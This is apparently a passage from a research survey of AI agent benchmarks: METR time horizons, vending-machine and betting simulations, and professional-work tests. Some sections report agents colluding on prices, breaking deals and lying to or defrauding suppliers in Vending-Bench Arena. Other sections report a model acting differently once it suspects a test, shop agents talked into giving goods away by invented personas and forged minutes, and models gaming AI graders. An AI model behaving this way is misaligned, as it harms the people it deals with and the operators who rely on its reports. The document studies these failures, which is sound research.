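| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that readers can learn nothing about reliable performance from the chart. The curve supports his first objection, since a user who needs an 80% success rate has to keep to tasks about a tenth as long as those at 50%, and extending the curve to 99% gives tasks of 20 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

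METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks a model can do may therefore get a higher success rate from it than the average.

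### How fast the horizon has grown

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which means it more than tripled each year.

In January 2026, METR revised its estimates in Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The estimate for models since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

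The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks, so its fall from 165 days to 131 is not evidence that progress sped up in January.

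| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from the January revision. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which is probably why Lee's April figure for GPT-5 is lower. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a figure of about 16 hours.

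METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. Faisal gives no such figure for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released eleven days before METR's update.

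This is faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The forecast and the result are only loosely comparable because METR changed the tasks in between.

### Why the recent estimates are so uncertain

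To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model can do and many that it can't. As Lee explains, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks to address this.

The uncertainty is greater because the predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, doubling the length of a task near the horizon lowers that rate by only ten percentage points, so an error of ten points in the measured success rate can double the estimated horizon or cut it in half. If the set contained ten tasks of about 12 hours, one more success or failure would change the success rate on them by ten points.

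The human times are also uncertain. METR measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Faisal says the human times in the November update are mostly estimates too. Measuring them is expensive. If five people each spend 40 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 200 hours of expert work, and some may not finish.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these problems matter. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Taking the failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

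The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every human completion time were doubled, every model's horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would look too short, and METR would be underestimating how fast the horizon has grown.

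A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was within this easier range, so the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is probably the greater achievement.

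### What the hours refer to

A time horizon is measured in the time people take to do a task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Claude Fable 5.2 and its subagents spent eight days working on an operating system, but that does not mean the model has an eight-day horizon.

The people whom METR times are also new to the task. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who already knows the project. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

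Separate short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways they differ from most jobs that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin also criticises METR for using a small and biased group of people to measure how long the tasks take humans, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace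 workers.

That conclusion goes too far. METR uses the same people and tasks to measure every model, so a rise from minutes to hours is strong evidence that agents have become much better at this kind of work. But Witkin is right that the chart doesn't show how much of a real job an agent could do. METR itself found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

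### Horizons on a company's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for agents on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually give them. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Fitting a logistic curve through both rates roughly converts these results to METR's scale. By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve through two points is crude, especially for tasks much shorter than two hours, but it shows that progress can look fast at one success rate and slow at another. On its own tasks, METR finds similar growth at both success rates.

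In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, an author and investor, uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to estimate the 80% horizon for real work. Naam's estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates from METR's trend are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

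Naam infers those longer estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by assuming that five more points double the 80% horizon. METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's human times are for experts who know the work, a tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The messiness of real work could explain the rest.

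Even with those caveats, OpenAI's data are a better guide to what agents can do inside an AI company than METR's trend is. They also show that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Work that a program cannot score

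The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful but rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", presumably a lower standard than being useful to METR. Models from a year earlier were clearly below that bar.

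Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release in September. One was a set of conceptual arguments, and another was a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

These results fit the pattern in software, where agents do best when a program can check their work. However, METR has only a few tasks that test judgement and no time horizon for them, so it can't yet say whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or started from a lower level and is improving just as fast. The higher rating for Opus 5.5 is evidence of some improvement, but a rating of "borderline" can't be converted into hours.

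### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across other fields, using existing benchmarks for science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and driving. Many of the human completion times were estimates. METR found that horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but their lengths differed greatly between fields.

In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons doubled every four months, computer use would take about two years to reach the level software had at the time, and software would also have improved by then.

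Driving was the clearest exception to the growth pattern, as the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. The method also fits driving poorly, because driving has no natural task length and the measure depends on how long the car goes before a person has to take over. Tesla's software is not a language model either, so its slow progress is weak evidence about agents.

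*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a separate set of machine-learning tasks and finds that one curve fits the results well from June 2023 to February 2026. But language models estimated how long the tasks take people, and nobody has checked those estimates by timing people. The analysis is therefore better evidence of steady growth than of any particular horizon.

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a horizon of a working week in software might have a horizon of only minutes in another job. The similar growth rates don't show that skill gained in one field carries over to another, because developers were training models on software, mathematics and computer use at the same time.

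## Managing a shop or a bankroll over many months

Few of the tasks behind METR's time horizons penalise mistakes or give the agent a limited resource to manage. A business does both. A shopkeeper might start with a sensible plan to buy cans at $1 and sell them at $2. Months later, the supplier may have closed, customers may want something colder, and one of them may be asking for a discount, so the shopkeeper has to revise the plan to keep making money.

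### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built Vending-Bench to measure how well agents keep a business going through such changes. According to its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each agent starts with $500 and one vending machine and aims to earn as much as possible in a simulated year. The agent searches for products, negotiates prices with suppliers by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets what customers pay. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the current version's rules, the agent pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing the fee for ten days.

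Version 2 is less orderly than the original. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods after a deal, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens. Its context holds 69,000 tokens, about a thousandth of that, and the harness removes older text automatically. If a supplier cheats the agent in March, the agent has to write a note about it and check that note before ordering in October to avoid using the same supplier again.

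The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs. These figures, from September 2026, combine the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with the company's later tests.

| Model | Average final balance |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
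| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

All of these agents multiplied their money many times over, but they could have made far more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. That figure is a calculation of what good decisions would earn, not a human's test score. Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, although the leaderboard's margin of error for Opus 5 is about $2,100, so chance could explain the difference.

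Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, despite leading several coding tests. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model suspected it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Contamination normally raises a score, but here knowing about the test may have lowered it by making the model too cautious to invest. If so, the ranking understates how well the model would run a shop it believed was real. But the small orders could also be due to bad judgement, and one ranking isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

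### Competing machines and broken price agreements

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices when they competed in July 2026. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

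The price cut was worth making. Suppose 90 people a day each buy a bottled drink, and the three machines share them equally. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles at a profit of $0.65 each and makes $19.50. If a price one cent lower draws half of the rivals' customers, the cheaper machine sells 60 bottles and makes $38.40. Opus 5 went further than Sol, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements.

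This behaviour has come and gone between releases. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up deceptive negotiation, but that Fable 5, which followed it, lied to a supplier about a rival quote and was the only model to start price collusion in its Arena games. In September's four games, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

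The final balance counts a dollar kept by not paying an invoice the same as a dollar earned from a good purchase. A real owner would have to deal with the resulting lawsuit, so part of a high score may be money the agent could not earn or keep outside the simulation.

### Claude's shop at Anthropic

In early 2025 an agent nicknamed Claudius, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and it talked to customers over the office chat system. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

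The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius agreed to what customers asked for. They talked it into offering discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a cube of tungsten, a dense metal that employees had started ordering as a joke. It priced metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

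A follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), covers a second phase, in which Anthropic changed almost everything at once. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its quoted prices rose and its promised waits got longer, but both became realistic, and Anthropic lists this checking among the changes that helped most.

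A second agent, "Seymour Cash", joined as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager shared the weaknesses it was meant to correct. Another new agent, which only made branded merchandise, was more useful because it took over a separate job.

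Weeks with a loss became rare, but no one can say how much of the improvement came from the better models, because the tools, the instructions and the customers' behavior had also changed. Anthropic notes that its employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. Those who kept trying still succeeded, and one convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague had won an election to be chief executive.

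### The newsroom shop

*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters became the project's new opponents in November 2025. They took over a machine with a starting balance of $1,000 and tested both phases in turn.

When Claudius ran on the older Sonnet 3.7 and had only a handful of customers, it was strict and refused to buy a PlayStation 5. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius bought the PlayStation, along with wine and a live fish, gave them away and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A person had to approve each purchase in this version, so the human check also failed.

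The second version used Sonnet 4.5, had an agent called Seymour Cash in charge and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while it refused to cut prices. The reporter behind the Soviet story then produced forged board minutes that suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making. Claudius told Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, and Cash first demanded confirmation from a real board member. But after the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

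Reporters competing to fool a machine are not typical customers, but a shop that sets one price for everybody can fail because of a single persuasive person. If each of 70 customers had an independent 2% chance of talking the agent into free goods, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or 76%. Payment software that blocked any price below cost would prevent this even if a customer persuaded the agent.

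### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) has agents manage a betting bankroll as conditions change each week in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, and can bet on the result or on whether there will be more than two goals. It has decades of match data, writes its own prediction programs, and gets the new results after each round. It must place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet can be for a penny.

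The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of a bankroll to stake:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each £1 staked. If a winning bet earns a profit of £1.50 per £1 staked and the team has a 40% chance, f is zero because the bet has no expected profit. An agent that wrongly estimates the chance at 44% would stake 6.7% of its money on the same bet. Such errors are hard to avoid, because an agent bets where its estimate differs most from the bookmaker's, and those are often the matches where the agent is most wrong.

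Each model played the season five times. The table shows its return on the starting bankroll.

| Model | Average | Best run | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

News reports often give 11% as the smallest loss. That figure comes from the paper's first release, which had three runs per model. Jacobs attributes the 11% loss to Claude Opus 4.6 in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer*. With five runs per model, GPT-5.4 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but the difference is not statistically significant.

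Grady and colleagues found that models often failed to act on their own analysis. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 did this in one run, which ended when the model accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own method in a single run. Each correctly blamed its losses on assuming a fixed 25% chance of a draw and exaggerating home advantage, but the model corrected neither error. Seymour Cash's surrender was similar, since the agents had identified the forgery before they obeyed it.

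### Whether there was any profit to find

An agent's losses are weak evidence of poor reasoning if no one could have made a profit. The Premier League betting market is among the most efficient in the world, and the agents lacked some information that bookmakers' odds may reflect, such as late injuries. The odds also included a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor who knows as much as the bookmaker loses about 5p of every £1 staked. At that rate, an agent with no skill and average luck would match GPT-5.4's loss of 7.9% if its bets over the season totalled 1.6 times its starting bankroll.

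Grady and colleagues reply that the agents left much of the data unused. They had specialists from betting funds draw up a 52-point scale for judging strategies. The best model scored 26.5% on it, and a human with two years' experience of football models scored 73.1%. The human made a 5.1% profit, but it came from 39 bets in one season, and the human's own model gave a 38% chance of losing money on them. Three runs of Opus 4.6 that were shown the scale followed much more of its advice but still lost 0.7% on average. So it remains doubtful that a reliable profit was available.

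The penny bets are a better answer to the objection. An agent that recognised it had no advantage could stake pennies all season and nearly break even, and GPT-5.4 did switch to penny bets in one run. So an efficient market is a valid excuse for failing to make a profit, but not for losing half the bankroll or all of it. GPT-5.4's average result is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, while Kimi K2.5's is strong evidence.

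Agents make money in simulations where sensible trading is guaranteed to be profitable. In *LemonadeBench* (2026), an agent runs a lemonade stand for 30 days. Every model made a profit, and the best earned about 70% of the maximum.

### Which failures have shrunk

Memory loss appears to be the problem that has shrunk the most. Sonnet 3.7 told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist and claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. In KellyBench, agents declared the task complete with matches still to play in 8 of the 25 runs. The leading agents on Vending-Bench now complete a full year with a small context window and finish well in profit, which would be difficult if they kept losing track of orders. Agents can still struggle with a heavy load. Fortune (2026) quotes Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson in June as saying that an agent is very good at a single task but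 gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

Commercial judgement has improved but is still poor. Sonnet 3.7 passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, and current models use their money far better. Yet the best balance on Vending-Bench is a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks possible, and choosing a business is harder than running one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a new test in which agents devise and start real companies, eight of the businesses listed had made between zero and four sales each and lost between $18 and $503. Many human start-ups also lose money in their first weeks, so these early results are weak evidence.

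Agents show less sign of progress in resisting social pressure. In the newsroom, Sonnet 4.5 had a manager and better tools and held out longer than Sonnet 3.7, but the outcome was the same. Anthropic blames training that rewards helpfulness, which leads the agent to treat customers as a friend would. Newer models rarely accept a price beyond a stated limit when they bargain with a program, but the program doesn't forge documents or argue for 140 messages. Nobody has published a repeat of the newsroom test with a 2026 model. The Arena results suggest that the newest agents are less naive than Claudius, although the agents in that test were themselves dishonest.

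Failure to adapt is the hardest to assess because KellyBench, the best measure of it, has no published results for models released after early 2026. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so there was almost nothing to base a forecast on, and in 22 of the 25 runs the agent had no general way to handle newly promoted teams. In one GLM-5 run, the agent noticed the problem and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on the other two promoted clubs. Runs in which the agent kept updating its methods lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs in which it never did. But most of the adaptive runs came from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were also stronger in other ways, so adapting probably explains only part of the difference.

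## Professional jobs that need several skills at once

The main evidence on how well AI agents combine skills comes from jobs that need several at once. A designer who replans a client's bathroom has to read a scanned floor plan, check it against photographs and measurements, build a 3D model and make pictures that the client will like, all within a few days. The parts also have to agree, because attractive pictures of a room with the wrong dimensions are useless. Running a vending machine, by contrast, takes much the same skills from month to month.

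Scores on these jobs vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how testers count success and how much the agent has to find out for itself. On AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 met 66% of the individual requirements on version 1.1 of the same test. On other tests of professional work, the best scores are 19%, 41% and 54%.

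### How small errors spoil a whole job

An agent that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time gets the whole job right only 36% of the time. The table shows how this full-pass rate changes with the number of requirements and the agent's reliability on each.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 20 requirements | 50 requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
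| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

A small gain on each requirement can therefore produce a large gain in finished jobs. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% on each requirement gains four points of partial credit, but its full-pass rate on a 20-part job more than doubles. Anthropic's own results show a similar pattern. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of requirements met on AA-Briefcase rose from 61.5% to 66.1%, while the share of freelance projects completed to a professional standard on another test rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. The two tests use different tasks, so other factors may have contributed to the difference.

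The requirements of a real job are rarely independent. One wrong figure in a spreadsheet can spoil ten later calculations, so failures may be concentrated in a few jobs. An agent that averages 95% on 20-part jobs could have a full-pass rate of zero if it misses exactly one requirement in every job, or 95% if it completes 19 of every 20 jobs perfectly and fails every requirement in the other. Converting one score into the other therefore requires the results for each job.

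A low full-pass rate is also weak evidence that a model can't combine skills. If a model met each requirement 66% of the time, independently of the others, and every task had ten requirements, it would complete only 1.6% of tasks even if it had no trouble combining skills. To learn whether agents can combine skills, one has to look at which requirements they miss.

### From a complete prompt to thousands of files

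OpenAI released GDPval, the best-known test of professional work, in September 2025. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes its tasks, which come from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors. In one, the model plays a police firearms training coordinator and has to write a formal report for the chief about buying new rifles. Experts compare the model's work with a person's. No model did better than people at every task, but in software development the experts usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to a person's.

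Each GDPval prompt contains all the details the model needs, a limitation that Under30CEO reports in its account of a rival test. A real training coordinator would first have to find out how much money is available, what the department's rules allow and what officers dislike about the current rifles. Those facts might be in a budget, a policy manual and a string of emails. Whoever writes the prompt has already done part of the job by finding these facts and deciding which ones matter.

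APEX-Agents tests AI agents on tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*, each task comes with files and applications, many of them irrelevant, so the agent has to find the relevant ones. About 90% of the tasks ask for a written answer and the rest for a file, so the test measures finding and interpreting information more than producing polished documents. Professionals wrote the tasks, but the developers also used language models to make them harder, which Epoch AI says may have made the tasks less typical of real work.

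AutomationBench covers routine office work in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent works with 47 software tools and handles customer records, inboxes and calendars. An agent might have to find a complaint in an inbox, correct the customer's record and book a call with the right colleague. A program then checks whether the records are in the required state. This avoids arguments about quality, but it works only for tasks with a definite end state, so it can't test whether a customer would find a reply polite.

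The table compares these approaches. Anthropic published the scores for AutomationBench, AA-Briefcase and the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects.

| Test | What the agent gets | How testers score the work | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | A prompt with all the context | Experts compare it with a person's work | Above people in software development (2025) |
| AutomationBench | Simulated business software | A program checks the final records | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
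| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of messages, transcripts and data files | Share of requirements met | 66.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| GDPx | A simulated workplace | Depends on the field; all or nothing in finance and law | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | People decide whether a client would accept the whole job | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch AI's staff work | What a new employee would get | Share of the employer's requirements met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

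### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done for money. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers on the job site Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The test leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, so agents don't have to ask what the client means or respond to comments.

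Three trained evaluators compare each submission with the freelancer's original work. Each judges whether the submission meets the brief at least as well as the original, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. An agent gets no credit for a nearly finished project.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. Its first score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's November results, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99 projects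 (41.3%), compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the rise to 15.8% came from better conditions for the agents. At launch, each attempt could cost at most $30. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee, and someone would still have had to check which projects were acceptable. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the true figure is lower.

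The early successes give little evidence of integration. They were mostly in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval, and many such projects depend on one main skill. Of the failures at launch, 45.6% involved poor quality and 35.7% incomplete work. In 14.8%, the parts of the work did not match, as when the design of a house changed from one picture to the next. (A project could fail in more than one way.)

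Fable 5's work was better but still flawed. One client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety showed three Fable 5 projects (the ring, a cartoon advertisement and a bathroom design) and concluded that none would pass as finished work.

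Freelance projects that took people longer were not harder for the agents. This conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizons that agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. That assumption fits software much better. The kind of skill a freelance project needs matters more than the hours it takes a person. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe a short piece of music.

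### Why AI graders overrated the work

Paying experts to examine every 3D model and video is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. The judge inspected the agent's work and the freelancer's in the relevant applications, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. They then used the same setting to judge two newer models.

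| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Out of 240 projects, the AI judge accepted 43 by GPT-5.5 and the human evaluators accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A cheap AI judge can therefore be used to compare models, but not to measure how much of their work is good enough to sell.

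The bathroom project shows how a judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface materials. To discover this, a judge has to open the model in professional software, rotate it and compare it with the picture. Agents are still weak at using such software, so the AI judge has the same weakness as the agent it is grading.

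The calibration made the problem worse. Earlier models often produced obviously bad work that a judge could reject after a quick look. Newer models produce work that looks right at first, so a judge that is equally strict misses faults that only a careful inspection would find. A developer could adjust the judge again, but each better model may require another adjustment, and the developer would need human evaluators to find the right adjustment.

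A judge like this could also distort training, much as incomplete tests do for code. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. That is a commentator's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but it is what one would expect from training with such a judge.

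Human graders are imperfect too. Under30CEO reports that experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a sample of GDPval tasks. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about five points less often than they agreed with one another, according to the Center for AI Safety. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed when the test came out, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree on 94% of them. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how reliably people judge borderline work, and that reliability matters more now that agents produce more such work.

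### Two thousand files and no partial credit

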